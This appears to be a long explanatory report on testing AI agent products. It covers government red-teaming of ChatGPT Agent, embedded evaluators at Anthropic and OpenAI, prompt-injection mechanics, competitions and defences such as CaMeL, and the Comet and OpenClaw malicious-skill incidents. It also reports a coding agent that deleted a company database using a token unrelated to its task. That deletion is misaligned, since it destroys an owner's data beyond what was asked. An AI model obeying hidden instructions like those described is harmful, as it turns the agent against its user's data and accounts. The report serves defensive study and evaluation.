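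A test of the model alone would have missed the software flaws, and a conventional security review might have dismissed them, as CAISI nearly did. The account comes from OpenAI, but it had little reason to exaggerate a serious flaw in its own product. The 50% figure is the success rate of one attack that experts built. It does not measure how many other vulnerabilities remained or how often criminals would have found this one.

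CAISI tested whether an attacker could turn the agent against its user, while the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested whether a user could misuse it to cause biological harm. From May 2025, the UK AISI team looked for universal jailbreaks, attacks that work across many harmful requests, in the safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave the team prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. The team could also switch off individual protections to test the others separately, and it disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts.

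UK AISI and OpenAI met about once a week. UK AISI attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI attacked again. This work led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some about configuration flaws that let harmful content in or out of the product without triggering moderation. By the end, a universal attack required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings during its development, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they finished. UK AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

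Both collaborations were voluntary, so that depth of access depended on OpenAI's consent. It also depended on OpenAI controlling both the model and the product. A company that builds its product on another developer's model could give a government team access to its harness, but not to a version of the model without safeguards.

Participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK tested agents together in a joint exercise whose results came out in July 2025. Singapore led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led those on cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity evaluations, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). UK AISI describes the aim as advancing the science of agent evaluation and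 building common best practices, so the results should not be read as a safety approval for any product. More such work may follow in Europe, since the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* mentions a call for tenders that includes evaluating the safety and security of agents.

### Is it enough to test the model?

Expert teams can't spend months on every agent. One online directory that Staufer and colleagues consulted lists more than 600 products. Testing only the models would take far less work, and there is a serious argument for it, based on three claims: dangerous ability lies in the model, a few models serve most products, and results carry over from one harness to another. If all three are true, good tests of a few models would cover most of the market.

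The claim about ability works best for harms that require rare expertise. If a model cannot help someone make a biological weapon, connecting it to a calendar won't change that, although specialist software or databases might. But much of the damage that agents do takes no rare expertise. Any competent coding model can delete a database if it has the password. Staufer and colleagues similarly object that safety-critical behaviour comes from planning, tools, memory and policies as well as the model's capabilities. A defender of model testing could reply that a better-aligned model would not have used a token it came across by accident, and that evaluators can test for this. Such tests are worth running, but a better model only makes the accident less likely, so it still helps to restrict what the token can do and limit the damage when an accident happens.

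Almost all the agents in the Index rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini, which is good evidence that a few model families serve most products. Each family contains many models that behave differently. OpenAI began routing Dots' tasks to other models within about two months of launch, and Cursor retrained Kimi K2.5 extensively to make Composer 2. Even so, there are far fewer widely used models than products, and evaluators already examine many of the major releases. Because many products share the same models, testing a model is useful relative to the effort involved, but it doesn't cover the parts of a product outside the model.

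The weakest claim is that results carry over between harnesses. Capability scores in coding often do carry over, with some large exceptions, but harnesses differ in what they block and how they typically fail. Evaluators can partly solve this by testing a model in a permissive harness, with many tools and no approval prompts. If the model does no harm there, it will probably do no harm in a stricter harness. This approach covers harm that begins with the model's output, but not faults that a builder introduces, such as the vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, or instructions that encourage the model to take risks.

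Model testing is the right way to check for dangerous knowledge and for tendencies such as deception, but it is not enough for deciding whether to give an agent access to a company's email.

### The case for testing every product

Harm depends on an agent product's model, tools, permissions and safeguards together, which is a reason to require a separate safety test for every product. But this requirement makes sense only if someone can test each product properly, the results apply to customers' actual use, and the benefits justify the cost.

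The whole combination matters, but many products differ very little. Two customer-service agents might use the same model, the same open-source harness and nearly identical instructions. Testing both from scratch would waste effort, so assessors could reuse the results for the shared parts and test only the differences. This requires the builders to record exactly what the products share. Even one small difference, such as the ability to issue refunds, may deserve most of the attention.

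Testing each product properly requires access and skill. A small builder may have no security team, and it usually can't inspect the model it rents. But many useful product tests don't require access to the model's internals. A builder can place fake passwords where the agent might find them, set up a copy of a customer database, and count how often the agent misuses either. The model developer can contribute its own results from testing the model for dangerous knowledge.

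Customers' settings are harder to account for. A test of Breeze's default template may reveal little about an agent that a customer has set to start automatically and run without approval. HubSpot could also test the most permissive settings it offers, which would at least show how much harm poor settings could cause. It still couldn't check whether a particular customer had stored a password that grants broad access in the wrong place. Only the customer can check that, and doing so requires an inventory of passwords and permissions more than expertise in AI.

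Agents that handle payments or medical records need a full expert assessment, but assessing every product this way would be an excessive expense, since an agent that can use only a calculator hardly needs it. A sensible compromise is to test widely used models in depth, test products according to what they can access and change, and have deployers check their own permissions. The main weakness is that each party may assume another has done its part. Staufer and colleagues warn that regulators and buyers risk false assurance if they rely on documentation that covers only the model.

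### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, the two companies began letting outside assessors work inside them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for this. Outsiders used to test a finished model shortly before its release. Such tests come too late to catch dangers that arise while the company uses the model itself, and they don't cover the monitoring and procedures around it. Models may also recognise that they are being tested, which makes the results harder to trust. Apollo's example is an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack happened long before there was a finished model to test. Apollo does this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the example supports its argument.

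Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may state publicly whether it considers the redactions justified.

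An early result shows how much redactions matter. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is broader than the categories Сизов describes. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep out confidential information that could help other AI developers. Readers therefore have to take much of the reasoning on trust, although METR listed the important evidence it could not discuss.

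OpenAI's programme followed on 16 November. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

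The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* illustrate how independent an embedded assessment can be. Transluce takes no payment and controls what its report says. But OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will also report which requests OpenAI declined. It writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

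In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised assessors employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

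For buyers of agent products, the scope of the assessments matters more than the dispute over access. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's statement that the initial assessments focus on models "during training and internal use". Some of this involves agents in real deployment, because OpenAI's staff use agents in their own work, and Apollo will examine whether models have misbehaved there. But a finding about OpenAI's internal monitoring won't show whether an online shop has configured its refund agent safely.

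All of these assessors work at companies that train foundation models. The three products in the Index with documented third-party testing also came from such companies, either Anthropic or OpenAI. Among independent agent builders, the nearest counterpart in the paper's case studies is HubSpot's penetration test, which is much narrower. Some builders may have arrangements that they don't publicise.

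An equivalent assessment at a company like Manus would need different access. Its assessors would read the harness code and the instructions, examine logs of failed and interrupted tasks, and try to get around the permission checks. They might learn more about everyday accidents than an assessor at the model developer could. But to trace a fault back to the model's training, they would need help from the model developer, which might also be a competitor.

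### When an assessment expires

An assessment covers one combination of model version, harness version, instructions, tools and permissions. When any of these changes, the old result is only a prediction about an untested configuration. That prediction may be good if the change is small, but the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effects. For example, a single instruction to avoid wasting tokens made Cursor's agent abandon ambitious tasks.

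New tools add risk by combining with the tools an agent already has. Twenty tools form 190 pairs, and adding one more creates 20 new pairs. Most pairs are harmless, so a tester can concentrate on those in which one tool reads private data or untrusted text and the other can send, spend or delete.

Showing that serious failures are rare takes many test runs. If an agent completes n independent runs without a harmful action, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below roughly 3/n. After 300 clean runs, that upper limit is about 1%, so an agent that handles 1,000 jobs a day could still cause up to ten harmful incidents daily. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs. At the $10.19 per task that Cursor reported for Grok 4.7 on Cursor's own demanding benchmark, those runs would cost about $31,000 for a single configuration. The calculation also assumes that the test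 tasks resemble real work, and the evidence for that is often weaker.

Builders can't repeat every test after every edit, so they need rules about which changes trigger which tests. A new model should probably lead to a full re-test, because it can affect everything the agent does. A new tool calls for tests of that tool and its risky combinations with other tools. After a small change in wording, a builder could rerun a fixed set of tasks that includes every situation that has caused trouble before. A customer who gives the agent wider permissions should repeat the deployment check, even though the product is the same. These re-tests require a saved test environment and a record of the exact configuration that passed.

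Some assessors already plan to repeat their assessments. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses companies instead of single models, and METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically rather than after each public release. Periodic assessment suits risks inside a company, where people use models before the public sees them. UK AISI took another approach with OpenAI's safeguards, attacking them repeatedly as the product changed. A fixed schedule alone would suit agent products less well, because a builder could replace the model the day after an assessment.

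Builders and customers also need to know when something has changed, because otherwise they cannot tell that an earlier test result no longer applies. A company that rents a model depends on its supplier to announce new versions. A HubSpot customer, whose agent gets its model automatically, depends on HubSpot as well.

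## Prompt injection: instructions hidden in what an agent reads

Prompt injection means placing text in an email, web page or file so that an agent treats it as an instruction. The attacker does not need a password or access to the user's computer. An agent that behaves well on its test tasks may behave very differently when strangers can write some of what it reads.

### Why models follow planted text

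A harness sends instructions and the results of tool calls to the model as a single sequence of tokens. The labels that mark each message's role are tokens too. Training makes the model tend to give some roles more weight, but no software enforces this. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys et al., 2025) describes such weaknesses as insecure features rather than bugs, because following instructions in ordinary language is what makes models useful.

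The O'Brien fault in the online shop's code was a simpler case of the same problem, because the database treated part of a customer's name as part of a command. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the name to the database separately. Language models have no separate channel for data, so a developer can't remove prompt injection by correcting a line of code, the way they could fix an ordinary software vulnerability. Attackers can also combine prompt injection with ordinary vulnerabilities. CAISI tested such a combination when it chained software flaws in ChatGPT Agent with a hijacking attack.

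Prompt injection also differs from a jailbreak. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two by whose wishes the attack defeats. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get past the model designer's rules, whereas in a prompt injection an outsider turns the agent against its user, usually without the user's knowledge. Some studies call both attacks "prompt injection", so their figures need careful reading.

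### Three conditions for serious harm

An injection can do serious damage when an agent has access to private data, reads content that outsiders can write, and can send data out or take other actions.

Suppose the shop's owner connects an assistant to the shop's mailbox and asks it to summarise new mail each morning and answer simple questions. An attacker sends a fake delivery query containing instructions, in white text on a white background, to find the customer list and email it to an outside address. If the model follows these instructions, it requests a search and then an email. The assistant has permission for both, so the harness carries them out. The owner receives an ordinary-looking summary.

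| Change to the assistant | Effect on this attack | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| None | The attacker receives the customer list | Everything the mailbox contains |
| It gets a separate mailbox for public enquiries | It finds no customer list | It could send fraudulent mail in the shop's name |
| It reads only mail from the shop's staff | The attacker's text never reaches the model | An employee could forward the message |
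| It can only read and summarise | The list stays in the mailbox | The summary could be false or incomplete |

Each change also makes the assistant less useful. For example, an assistant that reads only staff mail can't answer customers. The last change is harder to make than it looks. An assistant that can't send email can still leak the list if it loads links or images, because a web address can contain data.

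Even a false summary can harm the user. In one test scenario from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for urgent emails, and text in a marketing message directs the assistant to mark a critical deadline notice as read and leave it out of the summary. An assistant without permission to change the mailbox could not mark the notice as read, but a user who trusted its summary might still miss the deadline.

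### Competitions and a benchmark

Much of the evidence comes from red-teaming, in which people attack a system with its owner's consent. For *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, Zou and colleagues (2025) ran a month-long public competition with $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 participants attacked agents running on 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces, without knowing which model they faced. To succeed, they had to make an agent break a specific rule, for instance by disclosing another patient's medical records. AI graders judged the attacks first, and experts from government institutes heard appeals.

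Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. The paper reports higher success rates, apparently because it counts sessions, which can contain many attempts. By that measure, attacks through data the agent read succeeded 27.1% of the time, and attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded 5.7% of the time. Only the first kind is prompt injection in the sense used here. The researchers then replayed 4,700 strong attacks, and most agents broke nearly all the rules within 10 to 100 tries.

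Bazinska and colleagues compared the underlying models without building a whole agent around each one. They froze ten imaginary agents at the moment of an attack, inserted the attack into the context, and scored the model's next output from 0 to 1 by how far it met the attacker's goal. Each agent came in three versions: one with minimal security instructions, one with stronger instructions and more ordinary text, and one in which the same model also served as a judge. The attacks came from a game in which 947 people made 194,331 unique attempts. The researchers kept the 210 best and ran each relevant attack five times, which works out to 3,150 runs per model.

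Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most secure of the 34 models, although it was the smallest in its family. Larger models were not generally safer than smaller ones from the same developer, but more capable models tended to do better. Closed models mostly beat open-weight ones, though the comparison is slightly unfair because developers of closed models often add filters that the researchers could not switch off. The benchmark includes direct attacks as well as planted ones, and it doesn't measure how well the models do their intended work.

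Bazinska and colleagues found that letting a model reason before it answers made most models more secure, except the very small ones, while Zou and colleagues found no consistent benefit. Dziemian and colleagues later replayed successful attacks on Kimi K2, and the attacks worked 35% of the time without reasoning and 30% with it. Reasoning probably helps a little, but builders shouldn't rely on it to stop attacks.

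Their own competition, whose results came out in March 2026, added a realistic requirement. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final message to the user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to cause, so Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper limit for attacks that get a single turn. Opus 4.5's failures all fell within 13 of 37 scenarios, so its low average is a poor guide to how it would do on any particular task.

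The attacks also carried over between companies' models. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while those that had worked on the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. One template, which presents the conversation as a simulation, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. Switching suppliers therefore doesn't necessarily protect a builder from an attack.

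### Attackers who adapt

A defence can look excellent if its designers test it only against a fixed list of old attacks. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They repeatedly generated attacks, scored them, and used the best to produce the next round. For most of the defences, the designers had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

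Two of the defences were spotlighting, which uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, so their figures are not estimates of how often ordinary users suffer an attack.

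Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), mostly from Perplexity and Purdue University, collected attacks from live websites for *BrowseSafe++*. They took about 1.1 million suspicious pages that a deployed browser agent had opened over a year and had three models vote on whether each contained a working attempt to redirect an agent. About 58,000 did, or 5% of the suspicious pages. They then tested a sample of these injections on seven models, first unchanged and then with other models revising the text after each failure, for up to 64 attempts per task. Results for five of the seven models, as percentages of 1,024 tasks, were as follows.

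| Model | Original injection | After revision | Revised, to change the answer | Revised, to change files or accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1 | 30.7 | 40.6 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5 | 65.2 | 81.4 | 28.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6 | 78.8 | 86.0 | 59.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9 | 92.9 | 96.9 | 83.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6 | 95.4 | 97.0 | 91.4 |

The last two columns cover different subsets of the tasks. They suggest that the read-only email assistant would not leak its data but would still be fairly easy to mislead.

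In the newest study, from Google DeepMind in November 2026, researchers used AI agents as the attackers. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, noted that recent Gemini models and some Claude models now fail less than 1% of the time on attacks collected in the human competitions. To find out whether the problem was solved, they built 100 scenarios in which the attacker's goal was a harmless but irrelevant tool call, such as logging someone's blood pressure during a task about booking a tutor. They chose harmless goals to test whether the model keeps to the user's instructions when its training to avoid obvious damage doesn't help. Sixteen attacking agents in eight teams shared notes and had up to 320 tries per scenario.

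When Gemini 4 Argon was the attacker, the most robust model tested was Gemini 4 Argon itself, which resisted in 87% of scenarios over the first 150 tries and in 66% over the full budget. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 34% and 10%. The open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each resisted in only 1% over the full budget. When weaker Gemini models attacked Gemini 4 Argon, it resisted every time over 150 tries. A model that is safe from today's attackers may therefore be less safe when better attacking models come out.

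These percentages apply to models without the separate defences that Google normally runs around Gemini. A criminal who sends the shop one email also gets far less feedback than the attacking agents did. But anyone can subscribe to a popular agent and practise on their own account before sending the finished attack to others.

### Training by model developers

Model developers can train a model to ignore instructions in tool results. This protects every product that uses the model and requires no extra work from the builder. Models have become better at resisting these attacks. In the replays by Dziemian and colleagues, the selected attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. But training offers no guarantee, and Kurakin and colleagues conclude that defences should probably not rely on it alone.

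Developers that host their models can also add defences outside the model. Kurakin and colleagues tested Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's external defences on. An attacker based on GLM-5.3, allowed up to 25 tries per scenario, still succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios from another benchmark, AgentDojo.

### Filters and separation by agent builders

A builder can scan everything the agent reads and block suspicious pages, but false alarms make the agent less useful. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra, the best general model at detecting injections, wrongly flagged 14% to 15% of clean pages. At the 14% rate, an agent that opens 20 clean pages for a task has about a 95% chance of at least one false alarm. A small detector that the researchers trained wrongly flagged only 1.4% of clean pages when it read them as HTML, the format websites send. That rate would reduce the chance to about 25%.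 The detector also cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with at least $18.95 for the leading general models. However, its training and test pages came from the same collection, so it may do worse on other pages.

A model that detects an attack in a separate check may still follow it during a task. Across the 15 models that Chen and colleagues tested in both roles, 74% of the injections that a model followed were ones it had also flagged. A builder therefore can't assume that a good detector will also be a safe agent, and has to run detection as a separate step that can block the page.

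CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, takes a different approach and limits what injected text can do. It divides the work between two models. A planner receives only the user's request and writes a short program. A quarantined model reads untrusted material but has no tools. Suppose the shop's owner asks the assistant to send Anna her latest invoice at the address in her last email. In simplified form, the planner might write:

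```text
email   = latest_email(sender = "Anna")
address = quarantined_model("find the address for invoices", email)
invoice = latest_invoice(customer = "Anna")
send_email(to = address, attachment = invoice)
```

Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs these lines in order. If Anna's email contains planted text, the quarantined model may return the wrong address, but it can't add a line that searches for the customer list.

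The invoice would still go to the attacker if the program used the wrong address. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, explains that CaMeL's interpreter deals with this by tagging every value with its source and with who may read it, and by checking a policy before each tool call. Here the address is tagged as coming from an email, so a strict policy would stop the program or ask the owner to confirm.

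The builder has to choose that policy well. In the email example in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the subject and body of a message must come from trusted sources, but the recipient's address may come from an untrusted email. That policy keeps a stranger's words out of the shop's messages, but it would not stop a stranger from changing who receives them.

CaMeL's guarantee is much stronger than a low attack rate, because it doesn't depend on either model recognising the attack. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes the design's limits. It can't handle tasks in which untrusted data determines which steps are needed, such as "do what my accountant's email asks". An attacker can still distort the content that the quarantined model returns, such as a summary.

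*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was much more secure on AgentDojo than several simpler defences, including spotlighting, at a "comparatively modest utility cost". The loss of utility is probably greater for agents that need to change their plans as they go. In the O'Brien repair, for example, the agent learned that a second file needed changing only when a test failed.

*AgentSys* (2026) describes another design, MELON, which runs the agent a second time with the user's request masked. If the agent still makes similar tool calls, the untrusted material is probably directing it. MELON needs no fixed plan, but the extra run takes time and money. Builders can also limit the damage from any cause by narrowing an agent's permissions or having it ask for approval before risky actions.

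### Choices left to deployers

A deployer usually can't retrain the model or redesign the harness, but it decides what to connect to the agent. A business could give one agent access to customer records and another access to the web, with no way to pass data between them. This removes one of the three conditions for each agent without relying on detecting injected instructions. But neither agent can then do a job that needs both kinds of access, such as checking a customer's address against a public register.

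Deployers may have to do more to protect against prompt injection than they expect. Staufer and colleagues found documented defences against it for only seven of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index. Platforms for building agents, such as Zapier and Salesforce, generally offered optional protective modules and published little about built-in protection, so a customer who accepts the default settings may have no filter.

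### Perplexity Comet in 2025

The best-known early case in a consumer product was a flaw in Comet, Perplexity's browser agent. Chaikin and Sahib disclosed it in August 2025 in *Agentic Browser Security*. They found it while working at Brave, which makes a competing browser and was developing its own agent. According to the passage Willison (2025) quotes from their post, when a user asked for a page summary, Comet passed part of the page to its model without distinguishing it from the user's instructions.

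Beebom's *Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Can Be Hijacked Through Malicious Instructions* describes a demonstration in which a Reddit comment caused Comet to fetch a one-time password from the user's Gmail account and post it as a reply. All three conditions were present because Comet could open the user's email, anyone could write the comment, and the agent could send the password out through the reply box.

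The main fault was in the harness, which Perplexity controlled. The model also failed by following the comment, but models from every major developer did this at least occasionally. Better labels in the context would have helped, though the results for spotlighting suggest they would not have stopped a determined attacker. A confirmation step before Comet opened the email account or posted the reply would have given the user a chance to notice the attack.

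Only Perplexity could repair Comet, and Beebom reported that its first repair left the flaw partly unpatched. Brave later published a second attack, which used faint blue text on a yellow background. People could hardly see the text, but Comet's text recognition extracted it from screenshots. PPC Land reports that Brave notified Perplexity on 2 October and published the details on 21 October. Willison noted at the time that Brave's post did not make clear whether the companies affected by its latest findings had fixed the flaws.

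Perplexity has since done considerable work on the problem, including its part in *BrowseSafe++*. Sahib writes in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that the flaws affected the whole industry and that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in its browser, ChatGPT Atlas.

### Malicious add-ons for OpenClaw in 2026

OpenClaw is a free, open-source personal assistant that people run on their own computers and control through apps such as WhatsApp. Users extend it with skills, small packages built around a file of plain-language instructions. Most come from ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace. A malicious skill differs from a planted comment because the user installs it deliberately, but the attack often works the same way, through text the agent reads and follows. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) points out that the assistant's security then depends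 on everyone who publishes a skill.

In February 2026, the security company Koi examined 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones, about 12% (The Hacker News, 2026). Of these, 335 used a fake installation requirement to put a data-stealing program on Apple computers. The skills had ordinary names and stated purposes, such as summarising YouTube videos.

OpenClaw responded the same month by having VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, check every new skill and rescan all active ones daily. The service blocks known malware and uses a language model to look for suspicious behaviour. OpenClaw warned that this was "not a silver bullet", because a skill can use ordinary language to direct an agent to do harm, without containing any malicious code.

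The warning proved correct. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills on ClawHub between February and May that the scans had not blocked. One contained 22 MB of padding, which made a file too large for many scanners to process. Another made the agent recommend financial products through links that earned the skill's publisher a commission, so the publisher could profit without stealing passwords.

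Using more scanners doesn't completely solve the problem, because scanners often disagree. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) cites an analysis by Koc and colleagues of 67,453 skill submissions. Of the skills that at least one of three scanners flagged as malicious, more than 80% triggered only one scanner and 0.69% triggered all three. Either most scanners miss a lot or some raise many false alarms, and a user can't easily tell which.

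Responsibility for the failure is more divided than in Comet's case. Criminals wrote the skills, ClawHub distributed them, and OpenClaw's harness gave them the agent's full access to files, passwords and logged-in accounts. According to Unit 42, this lack of isolation is why installing a skill amounts to handing over control. The model developers were less responsible, though a more resistant model might have refused some of the skills' instructions.

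Related projects show that a builder can choose safer defaults. According to *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026), OpenClaw comes with ClawHub already connected, while users of the similar assistants ZeroClaw and NanoClaw have to install the connection themselves. ZeroClaw also restricts which commands can reach the network. By July, ClawHub offered more than 56,000 skills, so OpenClaw's default exposes users to more code and text than anyone could review by hand.

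Not every variant of OpenClaw is safer than the original. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) reports that 113 of 205 test attacks succeeded against the variant QClaw, including 86% of those aimed at passwords and other credentials.

The OpenClaw project deleted the five marketplace skills that Unit 42 reported, banned their publishers, and in June added screening by the chip company NVIDIA. But it could not clean the computers of people who had already installed a malicious skill. Some early malicious skills set up scheduled jobs that kept the attacker's connection open even after the user removed the skill, so users had to find and delete the malware themselves.

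## Who is able to prevent harm: model developer, agent builder or user

When Cursor's agent deleted the PocketOS database in April 2026, at least four companies were in a position to prevent it. Anthropic might have trained Claude Opus 4.6 not to use a token unrelated to its task. Cursor might have blocked the request or asked the user first. PocketOS could have kept a token with access to its whole account off the computer where the agent worked. Railway could have delayed the deletion, as it already did for deletions made through its website.

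Responsibility here means a duty to prevent harm. It differs from blame, which concerns who acted badly, and from legal liability, which determines who must pay. A criminal who hides a prompt injection in a web page is to blame for the theft that follows. But nobody can rely on criminals to stop their own attacks, so someone else must have the duty to prevent them.

The duty to prevent harm is hard to assign when several parties contribute to an outcome and none controls the whole, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. Each contribution may look harmless alone. For example, the PocketOS token did nothing until a program used it, and a programmer who requests a deletion usually wants it to happen at once. Staufer and colleagues see the same problem in agent products, where the work is so divided that no single company bears clear responsibility.

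A duty to prevent harm makes sense only for a party that can act to prevent it and knows, or could find out, that it needs to.

### What each party controls and knows

| | Model developer | Agent builder | Deployer or user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Controls it | Can't change it, unless it can train the model further | No control |
| Model updates | Decides when to release and retire versions | Chooses among the versions on offer | May not hear of a change |
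| Instructions | Can set the highest-ranked ones if it hosts the model | Writes most of them | Adds the task and sometimes its own rules |
| Tools | Can train the model to use them carefully | Decides which exist and which need approval | Connects accounts and grants access |
| Usage logs | Receives each prompt if it hosts the model | Can record each tool call if the harness runs on its servers | Has whatever the product displays |
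| Context of use | Has to guess it from the text | Knows its typical customers | Knows the business, the data and what is at stake |

Control and knowledge often belong to different parties. The deployer knows the most about how much damage an accident would do, but the least about the model. A developer that hosts a model may receive millions of tool calls without knowing what they mean. When Anthropic studied such calls, it had to use a model to guess whether a person was involved. A command to delete a table also looks the same whether the table holds test data or a company's only customer list.

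Users often have little information about what an agent is doing. Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index show a detailed record of the agent's actions and reasoning, and another six show only a summary of the reasoning. Twelve offer no way to monitor usage, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit. Users can't catch a bad step that the product doesn't show, and the experiments on approval prompts suggest that they also miss many bad steps that are shown. A consumer's duty should therefore be modest. It can reasonably cover decisions that only the user can make, such as which accounts to connect and which add-ons to install.

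### ChatGPT Agent, HubSpot Breeze and Perplexity Comet

Staufer and colleagues compare three products to show how much control varies between companies. OpenAI has the most because it makes both the model and the harness of ChatGPT Agent. ChatGPT Agent is also the only product in the Index that cryptographically signs its web requests. A website can confirm that a request came from ChatGPT Agent by checking the signature against a key that OpenAI publishes. The signature helps the site decide what to allow, and it could later help investigators work out what the agent did.

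HubSpot shares control of Breeze Agents with the customers who configure them. Breeze mostly works with a customer's own databases and internal tools, which limits the damage it can do to outsiders. HubSpot restricts the agents through tool permissions and user roles instead of filtering their content. A customer's employee who assigns those roles therefore makes safety decisions, perhaps without realising it. Enterprise platforms also generally leave it to the customer to tell people they are dealing with an AI.

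Perplexity makes the browser in which Comet works, so it could stop a suspicious action before the browser carries it out. But Comet operates on websites whose owners may have no relationship with Perplexity and few means of protecting themselves. Many sites use a file called robots.txt to ask automated visitors to stay away from certain pages. Perplexity argues that Comet need not obey it, because an assistant fetching a page for a user is like a human assistant. Amazon has threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent. A shop can apply extra checks to an agent's purchases only if it can tell the agent from a person.

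None of the three companies has much control over outside tools and services, but the comparison still supports a broad duty for OpenAI to prevent harm, because it controls nearly every other part of its product. The same duty would require HubSpot to prevent mistakes in agents it didn't design and can't fully observe.

### How builders and developers depend on each other

A model developer can publish a model for others to download, or keep it on its own servers and sell access through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, point out that an API gives the developer much more scope to manage risk, because it can set conditions in a contract, monitor use and block uses it disapproves of. They add that a few developers could gain considerable influence over everyone else if no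 one else can make the most capable models.

A usage policy, the part of the contract that forbids certain uses, works only if the developer can detect violations. Some developers make this harder by offering business customers terms under which they don't store prompts and replies. These terms protect trade secrets, but after an accident the developer may have no record of what the model received. A builder or deployer that accepts such terms should keep its own logs.

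Developers depend on builders too. A developer may never learn that its model tends to misuse a certain tool unless a builder reports it, because only the builder and its customers know what the agent should have done.

#### Windsurf in 2025

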